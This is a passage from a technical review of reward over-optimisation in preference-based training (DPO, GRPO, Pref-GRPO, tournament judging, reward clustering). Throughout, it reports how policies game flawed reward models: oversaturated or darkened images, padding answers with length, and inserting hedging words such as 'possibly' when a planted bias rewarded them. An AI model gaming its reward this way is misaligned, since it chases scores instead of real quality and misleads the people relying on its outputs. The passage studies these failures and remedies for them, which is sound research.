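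The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the good fit does not show that their formula is the correct one. DPO and SLiC showed a similar decline with a different model and a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Excessive length was part of the problem, since DPO tends to exaggerate raters' preference for longer answers. But a version with a correction for length also declined, possibly more sharply. A common check on reward models, the share of pairs they order correctly, would not have revealed the problem. Within a given model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on this measure had no clear relation to the win rate. Accuracy had been no better a guide in Yu's experiments.

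"Over-optimisation" fits these results less exactly than it fits the earlier ones. During DPO training, the policy does not generate responses to be scored, so no proxy reward rises on the policy's own outputs. Rafailov and colleagues say that reward hacking is not well defined for such methods. They found that quality, as judged by one language model, declined as training continued.

Their explanation is that comparisons leave too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. If A and B start out equally likely, DPO's loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. This is true of a policy that gives A and B a probability of 50% each, but also of one that gives them 1% each and C 98%. A real prompt has a vast number of possible responses, and nearly all of them, like C,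 are never judged.

The researchers also built a small tree of choices, with three options at each step, and trained on a single comparison between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data, and the probabilities of the preferred and rejected paths could fall together. The DPO results varied considerably between runs, which is to be expected if many policies fit the comparison equally well.

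Scores for A and B would not solve this, because in the formula for the best policy, C's correct probability depends on C's own score, which cannot be learned from any amount of detail about A and B. The example therefore supports judging more responses, but it gives no reason to prefer ratings to comparisons of the same responses.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They imagine a large pool of responses whose gold rewards vary independently around an average, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. A policy learns from M comparisons and may move a KL divergence of at most K, on average, from a starting policy that ignores the rewards.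 Its average gain then satisfies

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Up to constants, the gain thus grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

The part with K limits the gain from optimisation. A policy that ignores the rewards gets the average reward, and a policy within K of it can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it is optimised with perfect knowledge of every response. This matches the early part of the curves above, where the gold reward rises roughly in proportion to d.

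The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels give no information about any others, so choosing an unjudged response gives the average reward. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the judged responses that suit the prompt, and there are on average at most 2pM of these. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number.

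With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, 2pM is 6,000, its logarithm is about 8.7, and the gain cannot exceed 4.2 standard deviations. With a tenth as many comparisons the limit is 3.6, so ten times the data raises it by only 17%. If K is 4, the limit is 2.8 in both cases. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing K beyond 8.7 does not raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K at about log(pM), because a larger budget risks over-optimisation. The bound levels off and does not decline, but a policy trained on a poor proxy can fall well below it.

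The limit holds even for error-free comparisons, but it does not show that comparisons are worse than scores, because the argument about M depends only on how many responses somebody judged. If a perfect rater had given each of those 2M responses an exact numerical score, the unjudged responses would still be worth the average and the same limit would apply.

Scores might still get closer to the ceiling than comparisons. To show that comparisons can do fairly well, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a small set to find its full order. With 300,000 comparisons, this method can rank 774 responses, whereas 300,000 exact scores would rank 300,000. Because of the logarithm, the guaranteed gain from the small set is still within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling when the numbers are large. The theorem does not establish how much of that gap a better choice of comparisons could close.

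### The test with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with current models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten proxies for each setting, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each proxy to pick the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

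These peaks rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. A plain logarithm explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, the square root of the logarithm fit significantly better. When the researchers used noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones, the fits became somewhat looser, and the plain logarithm fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. In every case, each further increase in the peak required a much larger increase in data.

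Real rewards did not follow the normal distribution the theory assumes in the four prompts the researchers examined, so the fit does not depend on that assumption holding exactly. Other features of the test make it easier than the task a developer faces in practice. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer does not have. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one. All the preferences came from the gold model, so the experiment, like Gao's, leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want.

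### The missing comparison with scores

Gao's result shows that ordinal labels do not prevent over-optimisation by themselves. The labels gave a perfectly reliable order and contained no magnitudes for the policy to exploit, yet the gold reward still fell as the proxy reward rose. The DPO results suggest that the separate reward model is not the only cause.

None of these studies trained on both kinds of label and compared the declines, so it is unknown whether cardinal labels would have done better or worse. Christiano and colleagues compared the two only on how well the agents performed and did not look for a peak and a fall. The gold-model experiments could have tested this with little extra work, because the gold model had already given every response a numerical score and the researchers kept only the order. Training a second proxy on those scores and optimising it in the same way would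 show whether discarding the magnitudes delays the decline, hastens it or makes no difference.

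## Rewarding win rates within a group of outputs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained a text-to-image generator once on a reward model's scores and once on the order of those scores, a kind of comparison missing from the gold-model experiments. They did this to check their main proposal, in which a judge compares the images in a group two at a time and each image's reward is its win rate against the others.

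### Small score differences and large advantages

When researchers train an image generator with GRPO, a reward model usually scores each image separately. Wang and colleagues found that these scores kept rising while the images got worse. With a reward model called HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

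Wang and colleagues attribute the gaming to the division by the group's standard deviation. Images made from the same prompt often look alike, so their scores cluster. If four images score 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the standard deviation is only 0.007, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise or a slight bias towards dark images, then moves the policy about as strongly as a difference of 0.3 would in a group with widely spread scores. They call this an illusory advantage. They note that HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's and that gaming appeared sooner with HPSv2, although the two models may differ in other ways that matter.

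Win rates run from 0 to 1, so they are more spread out than the clustered scores. Wang and colleagues argue that this wider spread prevents the inflation.

### What win rates change

But the method also divides the win rates by the group's standard deviation. If a tie counts as half a win, the four images above have win rates of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their standard deviation is 0.35, so the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger spread and makes the average squared advantage equal to 1 in any group whose rewards are not all the same. Win rates therefore cannot make the advantages smaller overall.

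Win rates can even create a difference where there was none. If the two middle images are equally good but the judge has to name a winner, it will put one ahead of the other. The win rates become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the two equal images get advantages of +0.45 and −0.45. Not dividing by the standard deviation would not solve the problem, because a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.4. Ranking ignores the size of the gap, and according to the diagnosis, so does GRPO.

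Ranks do change how a group's advantages are shared out, especially when one score is far from the rest:

| Reward | First image | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | +1.73 | −0.53 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| Win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

With scores, the policy learns mainly to imitate the first image, and the order of the other three hardly matters. Win rates reduce the first image's weight and also reinforce the second. The difference grows with group size. In a group of eight, an outlier's advantage can reach 2.65 with scores but only 1.53 with win rates, if the judge ranks the images without ties. Tightly clustered groups can contain outliers too, such as a 0.75 among scores of about 0.70. However, an image that wins by gaming still gets the largest advantage under win rates.

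### Results with a pairwise judge

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. Their pairwise judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a model that reasons before choosing between two images. For comparison, they trained the same generator on scores from HPSv2 and from UnifiedReward.

UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, has 600 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image contains what its prompt specifies. GenEval and T2I-CompBench also test how well images match their prompts. PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic are models that rate images, and none of the three supplied a training reward.

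| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | not reported | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
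| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The pairwise judge did best on every measure. On UniGenBench, its largest gains over UnifiedReward's scores were in writing the requested text in the image (34 to 47) and in logical reasoning (32 to 44).

The table is much weaker evidence about gaming. Training on HPSv2 lowered all three measures of prompt-following, as one would expect from over-optimisation, but raised all three image ratings even though the images were visibly oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward's scores improved every number in the table even though the images darkened. The evidence that pairwise judging prevents this darkening therefore consists of sample images, in which the generator trained with the pairwise judge kept the original visual style.

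The paper also gives no KL divergence for the trained generators, so it is hard to tell whether they were under equal optimisation pressure. The table gives no error ranges.

### The same scores as numbers and as win rates

The fourth row of the table separates the effect of calculating the reward differently from the effect of using a different reward model. Wang and colleagues compared UnifiedReward's scores pair by pair within each group and trained on the resulting win rates. The reward model and its ordering of the images stayed the same.

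On UniGenBench, this conversion raised the score by 0.70 points, and switching to the pairwise judge raised it by another 5.14. The conversion therefore accounts for about an eighth of the total improvement on UniGenBench and about a quarter on GenEval. Most of the measured gain came from a judge that orders images better.

Wang and colleagues report that converting scores to win rates alone substantially reduced the darkening of images, and they conclude that training on relative preferences is the main stabilising factor. Since the conversion changed neither the order of the images nor the average squared advantage, the most likely reason is how win rates distribute advantages within a group. If a few very dark images had been getting unusually high scores, win rates would have limited their influence. In that case, removing magnitudes did reduce gaming, but they show the reduction only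 in example images. Blind human ratings of many images from throughout training would be stronger evidence and would also show whether the darkening had stopped or only slowed.

They also tested a noisy judge by reversing each comparison with 10% probability. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still above every generator trained on scores. But random reversals do not favour any particular kind of image, so a policy cannot exploit them. A judge that consistently preferred dark images would be a harder test.

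### Keeping the scores and dropping the division

A more direct response is to keep the scores but stop dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first example would then be +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, so a near-tie would barely change the policy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this change improved the quality and variety of a language model's responses when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry style reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proposes adjusting the division for image generators, partly to reduce the risk of gaming.

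The drawback is that nothing then limits an outlier's advantage. In the group with scores of 5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the first image's advantage would be 3.68. Wang and colleagues also object that smaller advantages only make the policy change more slowly, because a biased reward model still pushes it in the same direction. That is true, but it is equally true of win rates computed from the same biased scores.

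*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses win rates to detect gaming instead of to reward images. Each image's suspicion score is its win rate against the rest of its batch under the reward model used for training, minus its average win rate under two other reward models. An image that wins 95% of the time under the first and averages 40% under the others scores 0.55. Only the most suspicious images, about a tenth of the batch, receive a KL penalty. Using win rates makes the reward models comparable even though their scores are on different scales.

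He et al. criticise Pref-GRPO for the computation it requires and for working only with preference-based reward models. The conversion experiment largely answers the second criticism, since scores from any model can be converted into win rates.

### A reward that cannot rise

Win rates within a group always average 0.5 if each comparison has a winner, because every win for one image is a loss for another. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, point out that training therefore cannot raise the group's average reward, however much the outputs improve or deteriorate. A developer who trains on win rates needs an outside measure to detect either progress or gaming.

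Their analysis also applies to adding a bonus for outputs that differ from the rest of the group, a natural remedy for a policy that drifts into one style. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which includes the bonus that each output adds to the others' rewards. This reduces the bonus to three-sevenths of its intended weight in groups of eight and cancels it in groups of two. Gao, Shi and colleagues propose instead crediting each output with the change it makes to the whole group's reward.

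### A model that ranks whole groups

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, train language models on ranks from a Ranking Reward Model, which reads four responses together and predicts their order. To build its training data, they put correct responses above incorrect ones and mostly use an ordinary reward model's scores to order the rest. When the scores contradict the known answers, they discard the scores and ask a stronger language model for the ranking. Numerical scores therefore still partly determine the order the Ranking Reward Model learns.

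For tasks without a checkable answer, their reward is

reward = (number of ranks − rank) / (number of ranks − 1)

With four ranks, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the same as the win rates for four images ranked without ties. For tasks with a checkable answer, a correct response gets 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, plus a rank-based bonus of at most 0.1, so an incorrect response can never score higher than a correct one.

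The small bonus matters most when every response in a group is correct, because pass/fail rewards would then be equal and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Niu and colleagues found that the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training. The bonus creates differences in reward among the correct responses, and the standard GRPO formula enlarges them. In a group of eight correct responses, the advantages run from about +1.1 to −1.6, even though the rewards differ by no more than 0.1. For correct responses, Niu and colleagues then raise any advantage below −0.001 to −0.001, so the policy is barely pushed away from a correct answer. They deliberately use the amplification that Wang and colleagues blame for gaming. Whether this helps depends on whether the ranking reflects real differences in quality.

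One control suggests that the ranking contributed only part of the gain. On four mathematics benchmarks, standard GRPO averaged 36.3%. Keeping correct responses above incorrect ones but ordering the rest at random raised this to 37.5%, and using the Ranking Reward Model raised it to 38.0%. About 70% of the improvement therefore appeared without any information about quality beyond correctness. The benefit also depended on group size. With eight responses per group, the ranking method averaged 55.3% on a wider set of benchmarks, against 54.3% for GRPO. With sixteen, both averaged 55.4%.

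Niu and colleagues also repeated the comparison between scores and ranks on open-ended writing. They took the scores of two existing reward models and used them either directly or as ranks:

| Source of the reward | WritingBench, scores | WritingBench, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM reward model | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Ranking Reward Model | none | 81.33 |

As with images, converting the same scores to ranks gave a small gain, while changing the judge gave a much larger one. The researchers trained their Ranking Reward Model on data prepared for this experiment, which may explain part of its lead.

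Niu and colleagues did not measure gaming. They argue on theoretical grounds that the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so a reward model can learn extreme scores, and that one extreme score shifts the average for the whole group, which ranks prevent. Ranks did not remove the reward model's preference for long answers, so they added a rule that placed shorter correct responses above longer ones, in steps of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Without the rule, responses averaged 6,317 tokens instead of 6,013, with almost the same accuracy.

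### The cost of comparing pairs

Judging every pair in a group of n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for 8 outputs, 120 for 16, and 4,950 for 100. Scoring 100 outputs separately takes 100 evaluations.

In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, computing the rewards for one training step with eight images per prompt took 7 seconds with pairwise judging and 3 seconds with scores. With sixteen images per prompt, pairwise judging took 22 seconds and scoring took 5. The pairwise time grew more slowly than the number of comparisons because the judge processed many of them in parallel. Comparisons take longer when each output is a long record of an agent's searches and reasoning.

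Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, use tournaments to reduce the number of comparisons. They train agents to plan trips and write research reports, and they show the judge each pair of outputs in both orders to limit its bias towards one position. Of the five formats they tried, they prefer one that starts with an output the model generated by always choosing the most probable next word. The judge compares this output with each of the others to produce a provisional ranking. A knockout tournament follows, in which the strongest output meets the weakest first so that good outputs do not eliminate each other early. This takes 2n − 2 comparisons for n outputs, or 198 for 100.

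On the travel-planning benchmark, agents trained with this format won 32.5% of comparisons against reference answers, almost as many as agents trained with every pair judged (32.9%), which requires more judgements. Agents trained with a double-elimination tournament without the provisional ranking won 30.2%. As in Pref-GRPO, the method converts the final ranks to numbers between 0 and 1 and divides them by their standard deviation. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same tournament and normalisation before assigning credit to parts of an agent's work.

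In the main travel-planning comparison, the tournament-trained agents had a win rate of 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. On research reports, GRPO also reduced the share of tasks with a valid answer from 32% to 17%, while tournament training raised it to 99%. Most invalid answers came from agents that ran out of space for text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate scoring is prone to length bias, which would make these failures a form of gaming. But the tournament judge also saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the GRPO judge saw only the answer. A judge that sees the whole record can penalise wasteful searching whether it ranks outputs or scores them.

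### Learning from pairs and judging one at a time

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation that comparisons require by using pairs of responses only to train the judge. The trained judge reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score, so n responses need n evaluations. One rival method tested in the paper makes 32 comparisons for eight responses. Computing rewards took 210 seconds per training step with the IRPM judge and 560 with another pairwise judge. Training the IRPM judge took 22 extra hours but saved 61 hours later.

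During training, the judge scores the preferred and rejected responses several times each. In the best version, a score earns +1 if it is on the correct side of the other response's average score (above it for the preferred response, below it for the rejected one) and −1 otherwise. If the scores are 8, 7, 6 and 5 for the preferred response and 7, 6, 5 and 4 for the rejected one, the averages are 6.5 and 5.5. The preferred response's 5 and the rejected response's 7 earn −1, and the other six scores earn +1.

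Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the size of the gap, using the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins. Training collapsed because the judge kept pushing its scores further apart after it had already put the responses in the right order. This happened because GRPO normalises the rewards. If four scores for the preferred response earn 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the judge learns to give even higher scores, and the same thing happens at the next step. With the +1 and −1 rule, all four scores earn +1 and every advantage is zero, so training stops pushing the scores higher.

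This supports Wang and colleagues' account of how small differences can drive a model to extremes, and shows a case where removing magnitudes prevented the problem. The remedy worked because all the scores could count as successes at once. Pref-GRPO compares the images with one another, so a judge that has to choose will usually put one ahead even when all eight are equally good, and the pressure toward extremes continues.

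The protection applies only while the judge is being trained. A policy trained with the finished judge again optimises a numerical score, which it can game. Judging responses one at a time also lowered accuracy on one benchmark and raised it on another. Song and colleagues' judge ordered 79.6% of pairs correctly on the first, against 84.3% for a pairwise judge trained on the same data, and 74.6% against 71.1% on the second.

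## Grouping scores into categories

A judge that has to name winners will rank even equally good images, so win rates do not remove the pressure that near-ties create. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2026) proposes giving equally good outputs the same reward. The method sorts a reward model's scores into clusters and rewards each response by its cluster's rank. If all the scores in a group fall into one cluster, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

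### Discriminative ability and specificity

Suppose a user asks for the name of a Wimbledon singles champion. "Serena Williams" and "Roger Federer" are equally good answers, but a reward model might score them 4.1 and 3.6, perhaps because one name came up more often in its training data. A policy trained on these scores will learn to answer "Serena Williams" every time.

Viswanathan and colleagues describe this problem with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get scores within that tolerance of each other, so a reward model with low specificity is oversensitive.

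They define accuracy as a weighted average of the two measures, with weights that depend on how many pairs are equally good. The usual test of a reward model contains only pairs with one preferred and one rejected response, so it measures only discriminative ability. An oversensitive model can therefore get a nearly perfect score.

Oversensitivity leads to gaming when the policy can produce the irrelevant difference at will. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A project listed by MATS, a research programme for newcomers to AI alignment, found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. Favouring extra spaces is oversensitivity, because the answer is about as good without them. Hallucinated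 content makes an answer worse, so a model that favours it ranks the worse answer above the better one, an error that giving near-ties the same reward is not designed to correct.

### The limit of 5/6

A simple case shows why a continuous score cannot do perfectly on both measures. Suppose every answer is either good or bad. A bad answer scores 0 plus noise and a good one scores 1 plus noise, where the noise is equally likely to be any value from −0.5 to 0.5. Bad answers therefore score between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5, so the reward model never scores a bad answer above a good one.

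Let t be the tolerance, between 0 and 1. The scores of two equally good answers differ by more than t with probability (1 − t)². A good answer fails to beat a bad one by more than t with probability t²/2. This gives

specificity = 1 − (1 − t)²

discriminative ability = 1 − t²/2

average of the two = 1/2 + t − 3t²/4

The average is highest, at 5/6, when t = 2/3, where specificity is 8/9 and discriminative ability is 7/9. Tolerances above 1 give a lower average. With no tolerance, the model orders every good and bad answer correctly but gives different scores to every pair of equal answers, so the average is 1/2.

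If we replace the score with 1 when it is above 0.5 and with 0 otherwise, every good answer gets 1, every bad answer gets 0, and both measures are perfect. Programs that mark answers as right or wrong already give this kind of reward, although a policy can still game the check.

The threshold has to be in the right place. If it is at 1, the middle of the good answers' range, half the good answers get 0, discriminative ability drops to 1/2, and half of all pairs of good answers get different rewards. If pairs of good answers and pairs of bad answers are equally common, a threshold that cuts off more than about 18% of the good answers does worse than the raw score did at its best tolerance.

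Real scores for good and bad answers also overlap. The paper repeats the analysis with normally distributed noise and proves that a threshold halfway between the two averages still beats the raw score, at any tolerance smaller than the gap between good and bad. The benefit is smaller, however. The threshold favors the bad answer less often than the raw score does, but it also creates ties, so the policy gets less information. If the noise has a standard deviation of half the gap, the raw score puts the good answer first in 92% of pairs and the bad answer first in 8%. With the threshold, the good answer gets the higher reward in only 71% of pairs and the bad answer in 2.5%, while the rest are ties.

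### From scores to clusters

A developer doesn't know where the good answers' scores begin, so the algorithm estimates which differences are too small to trust. It runs the reward model four times on each response and uses dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units each time. The variance of the four scores, σ², serves as an estimate of how uncertain the model is about that response. For two responses whose scores differ by d, the algorithm then computes the probability that their rewards are within a distance Δ of each other:

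P = Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The algorithm merges responses into a cluster only if P exceeds a cutoff for every pair in it. It then ranks the clusters by their mean scores and gives them consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

For the two Skywork reward models in the experiments, Δ was 10 and the cutoff was 80%. Suppose four responses score 20, 17, 12 and −5, each with a standard deviation of 4. The first two have an 88% chance of being within 10 points of each other, so they merge. The second and third would also qualify, at 81%. But the chance for the first and third is only 64%, so the third response stays out of the cluster.

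| | First response | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 17 | 12 | −5 |
| GRPO advantage from the score | +0.93 | +0.62 | +0.10 | −1.65 |
| Cluster reward | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage from the cluster reward | +0.90 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

The policy no longer learns to prefer the first response to the second. But the gap between the second and third has more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.21, because they are on different sides of a boundary. GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, so a response that is only just above a cluster of seven others gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only passing response in a group of eight.

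Clusters also limit the effect of outliers. A score of 500 would put the first response alone in the top cluster, one step above the second. A sigmoid, which squeezes scores into a fixed range, would also limit the outlier's effect but would keep small differences between ordinary responses.

Dropout detects unstable scores but misses errors that are consistent. If a reward model always gives long answers 30 extra points, all four passes will give similar scores and the long answers will get their own cluster. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the variance is only an approximate measure of uncertainty, because developers usually train reward models without dropout. They also found that using 3 to 12 passes made almost no difference for one Skywork model, so the fixed distance Δ may largely determine the clusters. They chose Δ and the cutoff for each reward model using 13 handwritten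 prompts. Clustering lengthened GRPO training by about 15%.

### The trade-off on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models. Its Ties section contains prompts with one or more acceptable answers and at least three wrong ones. The researchers treated all acceptable answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They set the tolerance at 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt.

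| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

The raw figures support the paper's diagnosis. All four models distinguish right answers from wrong ones very well, but in more than half of the pairs that should be equal, they give the two answers noticeably different scores. Clustering improved the average of the two measures for every model, by 1.5 points for Skywork V2 and 11.4 for GRM.

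The value of this trade depends on the equal weighting. The benchmark's own accuracy measure requires every acceptable answer to score above every wrong one. On that measure, clustering lowered Skywork V1 from 99.0 to 74.5 and GRM from 83.3 to 35.3, and the benchmark's combined score fell for all four models. These drops exaggerate the harm to training, because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the whole prompt, while in training a tie only withholds a preference that the policy could have learned. But they do mean that clusters often mix right and wrong answers. The specificity figures also depend on the assumption that wrong answers are equally bad, so a reward model loses marks for preferring a nearly correct answer to nonsense.

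A plain threshold at the median score did worse than the raw scores for all four models, as the analysis of badly placed thresholds would predict. Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering them did not help either.

### A planted preference for hedging

To test whether clustering reduces gaming, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. They sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. In most training pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These hedging pairs made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to each dataset, then trained policies on the scores.

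With raw scores, the policies at first followed instructions better and then got worse. In the 80-20 setting, they also hedged more and more. When given a riddle about a place that is easy to enter and hard to leave, the policy at step 32 answered with a casino, "possibly a nightclub or a bar". By step 112, it was inserting "possibly" where the word made no sense. In the 90-10 setting, performance still declined, but the over-optimisation was less obvious.

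Clustering reduced the hedging in the 80-20 setting and preserved performance on the instructions. On the riddle, the policy answered "I am a Casino" with one mild hedge later in the response. It gave an identical response at steps 64 and 112.

The researchers also tried clipping, which limits the most extreme 20% of the scores. It worked well in the 90-10 setting, but they called it "disastrous" in the 80-20 setting. They suggest that clipping sacrificed the main objective when the bonus for hedging carried more weight. This is plausible, because the largest score differences should mostly reflect whether a response was correct, and the smaller ones its style. Clipping shrinks the large differences but keeps the small ones, which clustering removes.

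This is stronger evidence about gaming than the darkened images in the Pref-GRPO experiments, because the exploit was known in advance, a program measured true performance, and the results are averages over three runs. The raw and clustered rewards also came from the same reward model, so a better reward model cannot explain the improvement.

Clustering suits this flaw, though. The bonus for hedging was small compared with the reward for following instructions, so two correct responses that differed only in hedging would often fall in the same cluster. Clustering would not remove the effect of a larger bonus.

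A policy that gives the same response at steps 64 and 112 has also stopped improving on that prompt. Stopping was desirable here because the remaining reward came from hedging. But clustering could also stop useful learning on a task where quality improves in many small steps. Viswanathan and colleagues name slower learning as a risk of their method.

### Training with existing reward models

The third experiment used the four reward models from the benchmark test, with their existing flaws. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts. Half came from collections on mathematics and instruction-following, and half were ordinary user requests. The reward models supplied the only reward, even where a program could have checked the answer. The researchers paired each reward model with a weak and a strong KL penalty, and ran each combination three times with raw scores and three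 times with clusters. Tests on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) and one for instruction-following (IFEval) gave 24 comparisons.

Clustering improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons. The researchers count the other 14 as unchanged and report no regressions. One standard deviation is a low bar with three runs, but if clustering had no effect, there would probably be regressions as well as improvements. The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from only eight pairs of training settings.

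The original model scored 47.2 on MATH. Training on GRM's raw scores with a weak KL penalty reduced this to 39.5, while training on clusters reduced it to 45.9. Clustering therefore prevented most of the damage, but the policy still ended slightly below where it started. With the strong penalty, training raised the MATH score to 48.5 using raw scores and 49.0 using clusters. For this reward model and benchmark, strengthening the penalty helped more than clustering did.

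The claim of no regressions depends heavily on how the researchers define a regression. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average on MATH fell from 51.6 with raw scores to 33.4 with clusters. The standard deviation across the three clustered runs was 28.3, so the range around their average still includes 51.6, and the result counts as unchanged. If two of these runs scored the same, both would have scored about 50 and the third about 1. The paper confirms that one run failed because the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question.

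Under this rule, a collapse in a single run is harder to count as a regression, because it widens the spread between runs as it lowers the average. A loss of three points in every run would have counted as one. Three runs cannot establish how often such collapses happen, so it is accurate to report "no significant regression" but not to call clusters safe to substitute for raw scores. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way, and they found such failures less common with clusters.

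A program can check answers on the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks, so a drop below the starting model's score is good evidence of over-optimisation. These benchmarks cannot show whether clustering reduced flattery or padding on the ordinary user requests that made up half the training prompts. All the training runs used one base model and one algorithm, GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so gives small score differences an unusually large effect. An algorithm without that step might benefit less from clustering.

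### Turning "slightly better" into a number

Clustering discards distinctions that a reward model has already learned. Raters can also give the model finer distinctions to learn from by recording how much better one response is than another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, then treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded the other two levels.

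They propose giving each level a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer the first response. "Better" is 1, "slightly better" is 0.75 and "the same" is 0.5. Raters would receive this definition in their instructions. If z is the label's number, the loss becomes

loss = −z log P(first beats second) − (1 − z) log P(second beats first)

With z = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With z = 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, where the formula gives the first response a 75% chance of being preferred. For a tie, the best gap is zero. Training stops pushing two scores apart once their gap matches the label, which should make the reward model less oversensitive. This turns the ordinal label into a cardinal one, since "slightly better" now means an exact score gap.

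The method assumes that the labels are right on average, whatever scale the raters use. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first response. If raters can only answer "better" (1) or "worse" (0), the labels average 0.8, with a variance of 0.16. If they can also answer "the same" (0.5), 60% could answer "better" and 40% "the same". The average is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06, so the reward model learns from less noisy data. This reduces random error, but not a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for longer responses.

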